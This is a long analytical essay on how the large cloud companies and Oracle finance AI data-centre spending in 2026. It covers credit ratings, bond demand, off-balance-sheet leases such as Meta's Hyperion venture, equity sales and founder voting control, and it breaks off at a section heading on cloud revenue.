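In fiscal 2026 Oracle's operations brought in $32 billion, and the company raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity. On 9 July S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. FactSet's account of the decision lists surging capital spending, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. The most important of these customers is OpenAI, for which Oracle has contracted to build capacity. Oracle has to pay for the buildings and machines first, so its lenders are relying on OpenAI's ability to pay for years afterwards.

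Another cut by S&P would take its rating of Oracle below investment grade, and many bond investors cannot hold debt rated that low. S&P gave the new rating a stable outlook, so it was not signalling an early cut. In July, Moody's rated Oracle one step higher, but with a negative outlook.

Oracle's plans for fiscal 2027 give an idea of how a company near its limit adjusts. The limit has changed who pays for Oracle's expansion but so far hasn't stopped it. FactSet reported in July that Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion, roughly half of it debt, and to issue no more debt in calendar 2026. If Oracle spends its self-imposed maximum of $70 billion in net cash on capex, the remaining $30 billion has to come from operations or savings, which is close to what operations brought in last year. Customers' prepayments and hardware would cover the other $20 billion to $25 billion of the planned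 capex.

The cost of insuring a lender against default gives a market estimate of the default risk. InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in late October this insurance cost about 2.75% of the insured amount a year for Oracle and 1.16% for Meta. If lenders recovered 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, Oracle's price would imply a default probability of about 4.6% a year (2.75 / 0.6). The true probability is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance also charge for bearing the risk.

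The other four companies have much higher credit ratings than Oracle. *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026), which summarises an S&P report from before Oracle's downgrade, lists Microsoft at AAA, Alphabet at AA+, Amazon at AA and Meta at AA-. Even Meta is six steps above Oracle's present rating. S&P thought Microsoft and Alphabet had the most room left on their balance sheets, while Amazon and Meta had lost more of their flexibility. A downgrade would make borrowing somewhat more expensive for any of these four, whereas another downgrade for Oracle could cut it off from a whole class of lenders.

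### Whether bond buyers are tiring

Bond sellers collect orders before setting the final price, and the ratio of orders to the amount on offer is a common measure of demand. FactSet reported that this ratio fell from 3.2 for Amazon's March sale to 2.5 for its next large dollar sale. Later sales by other companies drew more orders relative to their size. The figures for Meta's dollar bonds come from 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026), and those for its euro bonds come from Rijo's *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (2026). Söderlund's *Storslam för Microsoft* (2026) covered Microsoft's sale, and Business Standard's *Amazon to raise over $5 bn in first sterling bond sale* (2026) covered Amazon's sale in pounds.

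| Sale in 2026 | Amount | Orders as a multiple of the amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, March | $37 billion | 3.2 |
| Meta, April | $25 billion | 3.8 |
| Amazon, by July | $25 billion | 2.5 |
| Amazon, September | £4 billion | over 3 |
| Microsoft, October | $25 billion | over 4 |
| Meta, November | $15 billion | 3.9 |
| Meta, November | €9 billion | 5.9 |

Meta drew the same ratio of orders to bonds sold in November as in April, but it had to offer investors a much better interest rate to do so. Its longest dollar bond paid 2.2 percentage points more than US government debt, a gap known as the spread. According to 金融界, the spread was nearly 0.9 points wider than in April. The November sale was also smaller, and total orders fell from $96 billion to $58 billion. These figures may therefore make Amazon's weak summer sale look more exceptional than it was.

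Microsoft borrowed on far better terms than Meta. According to Atkins, writing for the data provider PitchBook, the spread on Microsoft's 30-year bonds was 0.95 points, less than half of Meta's. On ten-year notes Microsoft paid a spread of 0.65 points, down from 0.85 in 2017, before the AI boom. But the spread on one of its older long bonds had widened by about 0.15 points during October.

Investors are not demanding higher yields from companies in general. At the end of November, Brill put the average spread on investment-grade bonds at just under 0.8 percentage points and saw no effect on the wider market from the new supply. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) had described a market split by September between cautious buyers of AI companies' bonds and eager buyers of most others. The fund managers interviewed objected to the amount of borrowing and its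 unpredictability, but were not worried about default. To the extent that buyers want extra yield because of the volume alone, outside money costs the hyperscalers more than their default risk warrants, which is a mild financing constraint in the economists' sense.

The amount companies borrow matters because funds limit how much they hold of any one company or sector. The five hyperscalers' share of new US investment-grade bonds rose from 6% in 2025 to 11% in the first seven months of 2026, according to *Chief Investment Officer*. Hyperscalers' gross borrowing is projected to reach $420 billion in 2027, 60% more than in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs data in the Reuters report. A fund that has reached its limit can't buy more, however high the yield, unless it changes its rules, and Reuters found that managers were already rethinking their rules.

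Selling in other currencies brings in buyers who still have room for the companies' bonds, but some of those markets are small. Amazon's C$14 billion sale in June was the largest ever in Canadian dollars, breaking a record Alphabet had set only a month before (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale*). Higher yields also attract money. Brill is holding back cash because he expects AI bonds to get cheaper, so at least some of the investors who aren't buying now are waiting for a better price.

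For now, the extra interest is a minor burden. Even if Meta had paid an extra 0.9 points on the whole $15 billion, it would cost $135 million a year, about a thousandth of its capex for 2026. An increase of that size won't stop a company that expects a good return on its data centres, but a shortage of buyers with room under their limits could. The first sign would probably be a bond sale that a company had to shrink, postpone or discount heavily. Alphabet came closest in August, when it had to offer buyers a large concession to complete a bond sale, according to a research note by the bank BNY cited by Reuters.

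## Do leases, private credit and off-balance-sheet vehicles raise the limit or hide it?

A hyperscaler that doesn't want to sell more bonds can have another company borrow the money, build the data centre and rent it to the hyperscaler. The borrower is often an off-balance-sheet vehicle, a separate legal entity whose debt doesn't count as the hyperscaler's own. Such a deal raises the limit on spending if it brings in lenders who would not have bought more of the hyperscaler's bonds, or if the lenders take on some of the hyperscaler's risk. Otherwise the hyperscaler still owes about the same amount, but as rent instead of bond repayments.

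### Meta's Hyperion deal

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to own Hyperion, a data centre campus under construction in Louisiana. The funds hold 80% and Meta holds 20%, and they split the development costs in the same proportion. These costs total about $27 billion and cover the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections. At the start, Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, the Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion.

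Most of the money is borrowed. Beignet Investor, a company that exists only for this deal, issued $27.3 billion of debt to the bond manager PIMCO and other investors. That is more than the Blue Owl funds' $21.6 billion share of the costs, presumably in part because lenders expect interest before any rent arrives. S&P Global Ratings rates the debt A+ (*Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*). That is only one step below Meta's own rating, which suggests that the lenders are relying mainly on Meta.

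Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029. According to Meta's filing for the first quarter of 2026, each building has an initial lease of four years, and these leases total $12.31 billion in rent, or about $3.1 billion a year. Meta can extend the leases to a total of 20 years, which would bring the total rent to about $62 billion if the annual rent never changed.

Meta can also leave when a four-year lease term ends. By then it would have paid less than half of what Beignet borrowed, so the lenders needed protection. Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends or doesn't renew a lease, and certain other conditions hold, it must pay any shortfall between the building's market value and an agreed threshold. The thresholds start at about $28 billion in total and decline over time.

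Suppose the total threshold has fallen to $25 billion when Meta gives up the whole campus. Meta then pays $10 billion if the campus is worth $15 billion, and nothing if it is worth $30 billion.

Meta also bears much of the construction risk, according to findvalue23's *Study*, a blog post that draws on S&P's analysis. Meta must pay full rent from June 2029 even if the buildings are late, although it gets credits later. It also covers costs above 105% of the budget. In March 2026, Meta put its maximum loss on the venture at $45.99 billion, about 1.7 times the development cost. That figure assumes the campus becomes worthless, and it includes rent Meta would owe anyway.

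### Why the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet

Under American accounting rules, a company includes a vehicle's debts in its own accounts if it controls the activities that most affect the vehicle's financial results and has a significant stake in those results. Meta manages the construction and will manage the property. But it concluded that the results depend most on finding future tenants and selling buildings, which it doesn't control. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this after finding the question "especially challenging".

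Meta still has to account for its lease and guarantee commitments. A lease goes on the balance sheet only when it begins. Even then, the company counts rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew. In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, Moody's (2026) took that to mean a likelihood above 70%. A company records a payment under a guarantee like Meta's only if the payment is "probable".

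Meta will either stay and pay more rent, or leave and perhaps owe money under the guarantee. Under these tests, if it is unsure which it will do, it can leave both the extra rent and the guarantee payment off its balance sheet. Even after the leases begin, Meta may show only the first four years' rent, worth about $11 billion at a 6% discount rate, while Beignet has $27.3 billion of debt.

Rating agencies can adjust reported debt themselves. Moody's counts leases as debt once they begin, and said it would probably add more where the reported figure understated likely payments. S&P added nothing for the Hyperion guarantee, because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the threshold. *天量资本开支的“来源”* (鲍, 2026) reported in August that S&P counts leases that have not yet begun if they resemble debt, while Moody's and Fitch leave them out.

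S&P's reason for ignoring the guarantee is weaker than it looks. Meta is most likely to leave if demand for AI computing collapses, which would also reduce what anyone else would pay for the campus. An appraisal made while computing is scarce is therefore a poor guide to what the campus would be worth after a collapse.

### Leases from developers and loans against chips

In a more ordinary lease, the hyperscaler owns little or none of the data centre. A developer signs the hyperscaler as a tenant, borrows against the lease, and repays the lenders from the rent. FactSet found that private credit (loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets) usually funds these projects. The rent normally starts when the developer hands over a working building. If the developer runs out of money before then, the hyperscaler owes no rent but doesn't get its data centre.

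Lenders may want a stronger company to guarantee a tenant's rent. At the end of September, Alphabet was guaranteeing $48.0 billion of other companies' data centre rent, up from $16.9 billion nine months earlier, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). If a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays the rent and takes over the space. It has promised another $27.7 billion of these guarantees.

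A company that leases a data centre building still has to pay for the computing equipment inside, which by a common rule of thumb makes up three quarters of the data centre's cost. Some companies borrow against that equipment. Typically a subsidiary buys the chips and pledges them to the lender, often together with a customer's contract to rent them. The customer's payments go towards the loan first. If the borrower defaults, the lender can take the chips, the contract income or both.

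The loan has to shrink at least as fast as the chips lose value. Suppose a company borrows $8 billion against $10 billion of chips and repays $2 billion a year. After two years it owes $4 billion. If its customer then fails, the lender recovers everything if the chips sell for half their original price, but loses $2 billion if they sell for a fifth.

So far the resale market has helped lenders. FactSet reported in July that rental rates and second-hand prices were holding up even for Nvidia chips launched three to six years earlier, though it attributed part of this to the current shortage. A customer's contract protects the lender only if the customer can pay. For many data centres, the customer's ability to pay depends on a few AI developers.

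Chip makers have also started to support their customers' borrowing. *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍* (董) cites a Bloomberg estimate that about $70 billion of financing relies on residual value guarantees, with Nvidia and Broadcom among the guarantors. A fall in demand for chips would reduce a chip maker's sales just as lenders called on its guarantees.

### How much the companies have promised

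The five hyperscalers' total of signed leases that have not yet begun has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) calculates the latest total from company filings.

| Date of the count | Leases not yet begun | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | $231 billion | Moody's |
| End of 2025 | $662 billion | Moody's |
| July 2026 | about $820 billion | FactSet |
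| November 2026 | about $1,300 billion | Sean |

These totals add up rent over as many as 30 years without discounting later payments. If the leases ran for 15 years on average, $1.3 trillion would come to about $87 billion a year, a little over a tenth of what the five companies' operations now bring in. Discounted at 6%, those payments would be worth about $840 billion when the leases began, more than the roughly $700 billion of debt the five companies had in mid-2026.

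Even Meta, which has plenty of room to borrow, has already promised more in future leases than its borrowing headroom could cover on today's earnings. It had $278.99 billion of leases not yet begun at the end of June, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*, and Sean found that the figure grew by 27.5% in the next quarter, to about $356 billion. On the same 15-year assumption, those leases would add about $230 billion of debt as rating agencies count it. Meta's headroom, calculated earlier without leases, was $129 billion to $195 billion. The leases begin at various dates up to 2036, so Meta's earnings have time to grow.

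Purchase commitments, a separate category, are contracts to buy chips, power, construction work or computing capacity that the supplier has not yet delivered. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta had $454.52 billion of non-cancelable commitments of this kind at the end of September. The figure was $237.67 billion in March.

In July the Japanese newspaper Nikkei added up the five companies' leases and purchase commitments and got $1.65 trillion. *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported this total as hidden debt. *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026) reproduced it from public filings, with $821.4 billion of leases and $829.2 billion of purchase commitments. Leung objected that the companies had disclosed all of it and that much of it was not debt. An order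 for servers becomes capex when the servers arrive, so adding purchase commitments to forecast capex counts some servers twice. Even so, the commitments make spending harder to cut, because the companies can't get out of most of these contracts without paying.

### The BIS's view in January

*Financing the AI boom*, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, described the move towards outside lenders early in the year. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) explained that the large technology companies had long paid for investment from operating cash flow and carried much less debt than other firms, but that their investment plans had outgrown that cash. The economists expected debt to fill most of the gap, with a fast-growing part coming from private credit.

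Private credit funds negotiate loans directly with borrowers and usually hold them until repayment. This lets them adapt the terms to a risky construction project more easily than is possible in a public bond sale. The funds managed over $2.2 trillion, up from about $100 billion in 2010. Their outstanding loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8% of all their lending. The economists projected that these loans would reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The average AI loan was $169 million, so the Hyperion debt was about 160 times as large.

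Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to the economy and the financial system to be moderate. American investment in data centres and chip factories was about 1% of GDP, similar to investment in the shale boom of the 2010s. Loans to AI-related companies made up only about 5% of the average private credit fund's lending. But the economists warned that off-balance-sheet structures might hide how much companies had borrowed.

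They also noticed that private lenders charged AI companies an interest margin of 6.2 percentage points, almost the same as the 6.1 points charged to other borrowers, while share prices implied exceptional profits. They concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much. But both prices could be right if AI companies have an average risk of default and a small chance of enormous profits, because a lender earns the same interest however large the borrower's profits are.

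The judgement of moderate risk is now more out of date than the analysis behind it. The projection for private credit assumed that yearly spending on American data centres would rise by $100 billion to $225 billion over five years. Amazon alone plans to spend $92 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, though not all of it on American data centres. Leases that have not yet begun have also roughly doubled since the economists wrote.

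### Leasing $10 billion of capex

In its second year, the hypothetical company Alder had $40 billion of operating cash flow and wanted to spend $55 billion on capex. If a developer builds $10 billion of the planned data centres and leases them to Alder, Alder's capex falls to $45 billion and its cash shortfall falls from $15 billion to $5 billion, although the same data centres get built.

If the developer needs to recover the $10 billion over 15 years with a 7% return, the yearly rent is

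$10 billion × 0.07 / (1 − 1.07^−15) ≈ $1.1 billion

Alder pays about $16.5 billion in total. If Alder had borrowed the money itself at 5%, it would have cost about $0.96 billion a year, and Alder would have owned the building at the end.

The benefit shrinks if Alder leases another $10 billion of data centres every year, with rent on each starting the year after. Compared with building everything itself from its own cash, its free cash flow in year *n* changes by

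$10 billion − (*n* − 1) × $1.1 billion

Leasing leaves Alder $10 billion better off in the first year and $5.6 billion better off in the fifth. By the tenth year the gain has almost disappeared, and in the eleventh the rent exceeds the capex that leasing avoids. Alder can postpone that point by leasing more each year, but the rent will eventually exceed the avoided capex after its leasing stops growing.

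Whether leasing lets Alder build more in the first year depends on its other lenders. They were willing to lend it $20 billion, so it could afford $60 billion of capex. If they treat the lease as $10 billion of debt and lend $10 billion less, Alder can still build only $60 billion in total. If they ignore the lease, it can build $70 billion.

For the hyperscalers, these arrangements probably raise the limit in part and hide it in part. Insurers and pension funds invest through private credit as well as bonds, and a bond fund that already holds as much Meta debt as its rules allow may still be able to buy Beignet's debt. These lenders add capacity because the number of willing buyers constrains the strongest companies more immediately than the risk of default does. They do much less to relax the limit set by future cash flow, because rating agencies eventually count most of the leases as debt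 and the tenant pays the rent from the same income that supports its bonds.

Leasing also makes the limit harder to see. In the example, Alder's reported capex falls by 18%, but it gets the same amount of computing. Comparing capex with operating cash flow therefore understates how much a company is spending if it leases a lot.

### Who loses if demand fails

If demand for AI computing fell sharply, a hyperscaler with firm leases would have to keep paying rent for space it didn't need, and its shareholders would bear that loss first. If Meta left Hyperion, its shareholders would also bear the cost of the guarantee. The Blue Owl funds would lose money if the guarantee didn't cover the whole fall in the campus's value, and Beignet's lenders would lose money if the shortfall was larger still or if Meta couldn't pay.

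Private lenders are more exposed when the tenant is a young AI company without a guarantor. If the tenant stops paying, the developer's owners lose their investment first, and then the lenders are left with a building or chips that few others want. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, predicts that the American government will end up holding much of this risk through a bailout, though the lenders have no government guarantee now.

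Funding can stop before lenders suffer large losses. Many private credit funds lock in their investors' money for years, which protects the funds against sudden withdrawals. But each new data centre needs a new loan, and existing loans to AI-related companies last 4.7 years on average, so many developers will have to refinance. If a few tenants default or appraisals fall, lenders can immediately refuse new projects, even while older projects keep repaying their loans.

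A change in how rating agencies treat these deals could have a similar effect without any fall in demand. After Moody's published its criticism in February, IFR quoted a technology analyst at a large bank who expected that companies would have to do "much more of this stuff on the books" if the structures stopped working. They would then have to sell more of their own bonds to investors already worried about the volume.

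This financing has already become more expensive. 鲍 reported in August that the yield on Beignet's debt had climbed from a low of 5.65% the previous autumn to about 6.95%, partly because yields on US government debt had risen. At the higher yield, a new vehicle of the same size would owe about $355 million more interest a year. To recover that from the tenant, it would have to charge about 12% more rent than Hyperion does.

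## How much spending will shareholders accept?

Lenders and landlords have a contractual right to be paid. Shareholders own whatever is left after a company has paid everyone else, so they take the first loss if a hyperscaler builds too much. They can't demand their money back, but they can sell their shares, vote against the directors or refuse to buy new shares.

### What a lower share price does

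A fall in the share price takes no cash from the company. It matters when the company wants to sell new shares, because each one then raises less. The part of the company that existing shareholders give up is

share given up = money raised / (market value before the sale + money raised)

Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% on 29 October, erasing $500 billion of market value, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). That implies the company was worth about $4 trillion before the fall and $3.5 trillion after it. To raise $85 billion, as Alphabet arranged to do in June, shareholders would have had to give up 2.1% of the company before the fall and 2.4% after it. The fall therefore made little difference to how much Alphabet could afford to raise, even though it was the company's worst trading day ever.

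The share price matters more to a company that needs to raise a lot of money relative to its value. Meta's management forecast in May that the company would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*). Meta is worth about $1.6 trillion at its late-October price of $625 a share. Selling $300 billion of new shares at that price would reduce existing shareholders' stake by 16%, or by 27% if the price were half as high.

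A lower share price also makes it more expensive to pay staff in shares. Meta recorded $21 billion of pay in shares in the first nine months of 2026, and after a 7% fall in the share price it has to give staff 7.5% more shares to pay them the same amount. It used to offset the shares it gave staff by buying back stock, which cost $26.3 billion in 2025, but it has bought none for four quarters (Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*).

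A low share price also puts pressure on directors. An activist investor can buy a stake, publish demands and ask the other shareholders to replace the board. Directors may cut spending to avoid this.

### Jensen's case for making managers ask

In Myers and Majluf's model, the extra cost of outside money stops companies from making good investments. Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that having to ask investors for money can also stop bad ones. Jensen defined "free cash flow" as the cash left after a company has funded every project that should earn more than its cost of capital. Managers ought to pay that cash out to shareholders. But running a larger company brings managers more power and usually more pay, so they are tempted to spend the cash on projects that lose value.

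Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. After 1973, high prices brought the companies more cash than they could profitably invest in exploration. They kept exploring anyway, and also bought retailers and manufacturers.

Jensen argues that debt disciplines managers because a company must pay interest but can skip a dividend. A fast-growing company with no spare cash needs less of this discipline because it has to keep raising money from investors, who can judge its plans each time. By this argument, investors gained more control over the hyperscalers at about the time the companies' capex passed their operating cash flow. Until then, managers could build data centres without persuading anyone outside the company.

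Investors' control over spending is only as good as their judgement, and during a boom they may be as optimistic as the managers. Selling shares also disciplines managers less than borrowing does, because the buyers have no right to any payment.

If shareholders think a company is wasting money, its share price should fall when it announces more spending. Jensen cited John McConnell and Chris Muscarella, who found that share prices usually rose when industrial companies announced higher capex. But when oil companies announced more exploration between 1975 and 1981, their share prices fell.

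### Founders who can't be outvoted

Shareholders' objections have less force if one person controls the vote. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of Meta but has 60.6% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each and the publicly traded ones carry one. If he owned all of the ten-vote shares and no others, a stake of *s* would give him

share of votes = 10*s* / (10*s* + 1 − *s*)

For a stake of 13.4% the formula gives 60.7%, almost exactly the reported figure. He would keep his majority until his stake fell to one eleventh, or 9.1%. To dilute him that far, Meta would have to issue 47% more shares, worth about $750 billion at the October price. Gerut reports a similar figure, about $700 billion, from Meta's filing.

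Meta could therefore have sold an enormous number of ordinary shares without ending Zuckerberg's voting majority. But he told a committee of independent directors that he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power at all. The two sides negotiated for eight months, over 33 committee meetings, and at one point the directors discussed resigning. They settled on a new Class C share with no votes. Once the change takes effect on 19 January 2027, each shareholder will receive one Class C share for every share they hold.

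According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, holding companies linked to Zuckerberg approved the company's plan for non-voting Class C shares with 56.1% of the votes, and Meta will hold no shareholder meeting on it. Some shareholders have sued to block it (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). The plan serves another purpose besides raising money, since Zuckerberg could sell some of his Class C shares to pay a proposed Californian wealth tax without losing votes.

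Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also own ten-vote shares, which have long given them a majority of the votes between them. Alphabet already has non-voting shares, and in June it sold them for only 1% less than its one-vote shares, since investors pay very little for a vote that can't change the outcome.

Even so, founder control is probably not the main reason spending continues. Amazon and Microsoft have no special voting shares, and Amazon is spending more than any of the others. Founders also lose money when the share price falls. Zuckerberg's stake is worth about $210 billion, so a 7% fall would cost him roughly $15 billion, far more than a hired manager with a small holding would lose.

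Zuckerberg has given way to shareholders before, even though he had majority control of Meta and nobody could have forced him to. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter owned Meta shares, published an open letter asking the company to cut its staff costs by a fifth and its capex by $5 billion a year. Days later Meta reported its quarterly results, and its shares fell by about a quarter. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November, and by February it had lowered its planned capex for 2023 from $34–39 billion to $30–33 billion.

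### The return of share sales

Large technology companies had spent years buying back their own shares. Alphabet (2026) reversed this in June, when it arranged to raise $84.75 billion.

| Part of the raise | Amount | Stated use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary shares sold to the public | $18 billion | General purposes, including capex |
| Convertible preferred shares | $16.75 billion | General purposes, including capex |
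| Shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | $10 billion | General purposes, including capex |
| Programme of later share sales | up to $40 billion | Mainly taxes on employees' shares |

The first three parts come to $44.75 billion. The underwriting banks then exercised their options to buy more, which brought the total to about $90 billion (Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026)). About $50 billion was therefore available for capex, a quarter of what Alphabet plans to spend in 2026.

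Some of the $40 billion programme helps pay for capex indirectly. When employees receive shares, Alphabet withholds some and pays the tax due in cash. It expected to cover about $30 billion of these 2026 taxes by selling new shares. As FactSet pointed out, this frees the same amount of its own cash for other uses.

The preferred shares pay 6.25% a year and turn into ordinary shares in May 2029. In return for the income, buyers give up roughly the first 25% of any rise in the share price but bear the full loss if it falls.

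Alphabet sold shares even though it had other sources of money, whereas Myers and Majluf's theory predicts that companies do so only as a last resort. At the end of March it had $127 billion in cash and securities, more than its debt even after it borrowed another $20 billion that spring. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that the company wanted to keep a strong balance sheet while it spent more. The price was also good, since Alphabet was the only hyperscaler whose shares beat the S&P 500 in the year to July. Investors ordered more than was on offer, and the sale to the public became the largest ever by an already listed American company, according to data cited in Davis Polk's *Alphabet $90 Billion Equity and Equity-Linked Offerings*.

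Oracle has less choice because its credit rating leaves it little room to borrow. It plans to raise $40 billion this fiscal year, about half of it in equity, compared with $5 billion of equity last year.

Meta launched its own sale on 26 October, five days after its results. It was the company's first issue of new stock since 2013 (Hoffman (2026), in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*). The plan has three parts:

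- $25 billion of ordinary voting shares, increased from $22.5 billion at launch
- $12.5 billion of convertible preferred shares
- up to $60 billion of later share sales, possibly starting in the first quarter of 2027, which Hoffman expects to consist of the new non-voting shares.

The total is $97.5 billion, but most of the cash will come later, if at all. Meta had not finalised the $60 billion programme when announcing it, according to Morningstar's *Meta Plans $35 Billion Stock Offering to Power AI Buildout* (2026). The $25 billion sale uses forward agreements, under which banks sell borrowed shares to investors now and Meta delivers new shares to the banks later. Meta has largely fixed its price at $625 a share, but it gets the money only on delivery, which is due by 19 November 2027 (EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026)). The 40 million new voting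 shares will reduce Zuckerberg's voting power by only about 0.4 percentage points.

### How shareholders reacted in October

The third-quarter results allow a rough version of the test Jensen cited. The price changes come from Phillips for Meta, 王 for Alphabet and Chittum for the other two.

| Company | Share price | News about spending | Other news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | −7% | Bottom of 2026 range up by $5 billion | Revenue above estimates; $9.9 billion legal charge; new share class |
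| Alphabet | −12.6% | 2026 plan confirmed | Weak search revenue; $8.7 billion paper loss on investments |
| Amazon | about −7% after hours | 2026 plan confirmed | Revenue and earnings below estimates; weak holiday forecast |
| Microsoft | about +4% after hours | 2026 plan down by $5 billion | Revenue and earnings above estimates; faster cloud growth |

Alphabet's shares fell furthest, although it didn't change its spending plan for the year. Its search revenue grew by 12%, down from 19% at the start of the year and below the 15% analysts had expected. Investors feared that AI was taking users away from search. David Wagner, a fund manager quoted by Gerut, thought the cloud business had done its job and "the problem is everything else". Luke Lango, an analyst, blamed Alphabet's use of shareholders' money to pay for data centres. But Alphabet had announced its share sale in June, so only the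 growing cash shortfall was new. The weak search figures probably explain more of the fall.

Meta's 7% share price fall is better evidence of a reaction to spending, because the company's revenue and adjusted earnings beat expectations. The fall cut Meta's market value by about $120 billion. The legal charge was $9.9 billion, and even the whole $18 billion settlement would explain less than a sixth of the loss. Excluding the charge, operating profit rose by 11.4% while revenue rose by 26%, so Meta's other costs were growing much faster than its sales.

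The increase in Meta's 2026 guidance was also far too small to explain $120 billion directly. Shareholders may have been worried about spending in later years, for which Meta gave no figure. They may also have disliked the new share class Meta announced the same day, which made a large share sale more likely.

Amazon and Microsoft don't help to separate the causes. Amazon disappointed investors on sales and profit while its cash shortfall grew. Microsoft beat expectations on both, spent less than analysts had forecast, and still had cash left over. Its Azure cloud business grew 48%, up from 43% in the previous quarter.

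Shareholders seem to care more about what the spending earns than about its size. FactSet noted that Meta's shares rose by 17% in the first half of July, after reports that it might rent out its spare computing capacity. Renting it out would bring in revenue from data centres that now mostly serve Meta itself, but would not reduce Meta's capital spending.

By the end of October, no hyperscaler had cut its spending plans in response to the market. Microsoft announced its reduction with its results, before the market had reacted, and 王 attributed the quarter's lower spending to late deliveries from suppliers. Tesla, a much smaller spender, also announced its cut with its results, lowering its 2026 plan from over $25 billion to over $20 billion. Meta responded to its lower share price by selling more shares, and in November it also sold bonds.

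### Developers that live on investors' money

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, usually has no advertising or software business to pay for its computing. Investors must cover whatever its customers don't. If they refuse, the developer must cut spending quickly, whereas Alphabet could keep building a great deal from operating cash flow alone.

Anthropic's commitments show how much AI spending depends on investors' support. The company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $278.5 billion for computing, according to its prospectus of 10 November, as reported in Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). It owes this whether or not it uses the machines. That is about seven years of its compute and infrastructure spending at the third-quarter rate, so the commitments make sense only if the company keeps growing fast or can keep raising money.

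OpenAI has depended heavily on SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that has put $54.6 billion into the company and values its stake at $99.6 billion. SoftBank won't realize that $45 billion gain until it sells, which a stock market listing would make easier. In July FactSet expected Anthropic to list in 2026 and OpenAI in 2027, and described the hyperscalers as racing to raise money before those listings.

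Meta's directors wanted to create the new shares quickly, partly because fundraising by Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had led to "an increasingly challenging environment for raising capital", according to a passage of the filing that Rijo quotes. They acknowledged that Meta had enough money for its current needs. They were defending a disputed plan, so they had a reason to stress the urgency. Meta was able to increase its sale by $2.5 billion a day after launching it.

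Companies still compete to some extent for the same money. A fund near its limit for technology companies may have to sell something else before it can buy shares in a newly listed Anthropic. Meta gave shareholders $26.3 billion in 2025 that they could reinvest elsewhere, but it is now asking them for money, so the end of buybacks makes this competition worse.

However, Anthropic will spend much of the money it raises from investors on computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. That spending adds to the operating cash flow that pays for their capex. Meta is not one of those suppliers, so it has more reason to regard Anthropic's fundraising as a threat.

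### Restraint, or only a lower price

Investors may already be restraining spending. Alphabet had its worst day on the stock market, Meta's shares fell despite good sales, and both companies have stopped buying back stock. Managers who expect investors to become less tolerant of spending might also quietly approve fewer projects, which would not show up in guidance for a year that is nearly over.

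The other reading, that investors change the share price while the spending continues, fits the events of 2026 better. Alphabet and Meta both increased their share sales because buyers wanted more, and Amazon still expects to spend more in 2027 after its shares fell. At current valuations, a fall of 7% or 13% raises the cost of issuing new shares too little to change a decision about a data centre.

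Meta's retreat in 2022 followed a much larger fall in its share price, when shareholders doubted that the investment would ever pay off. A similar loss of confidence could restrain spending now, even before the companies reach their borrowing limits. The companies will give 2027 spending plans with their next results, the first plans made since October's falls. If shareholders are already holding spending back, those plans should total well below the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald expects from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and late deliveries or weak demand should not explain the difference.

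## Can AI revenue grow fast enough to lift the cash-flow limit?

Spending on data centres should later raise the hyperscalers' operating cash flow. If that cash flow grows fast enough, the shortfall that opened in the third quarter of 2026 will close without spending cuts. This is a serious objection to the view that company finances will limit AI spending first, and the autumn's results made it harder to dismiss.

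### What the cloud businesses earn

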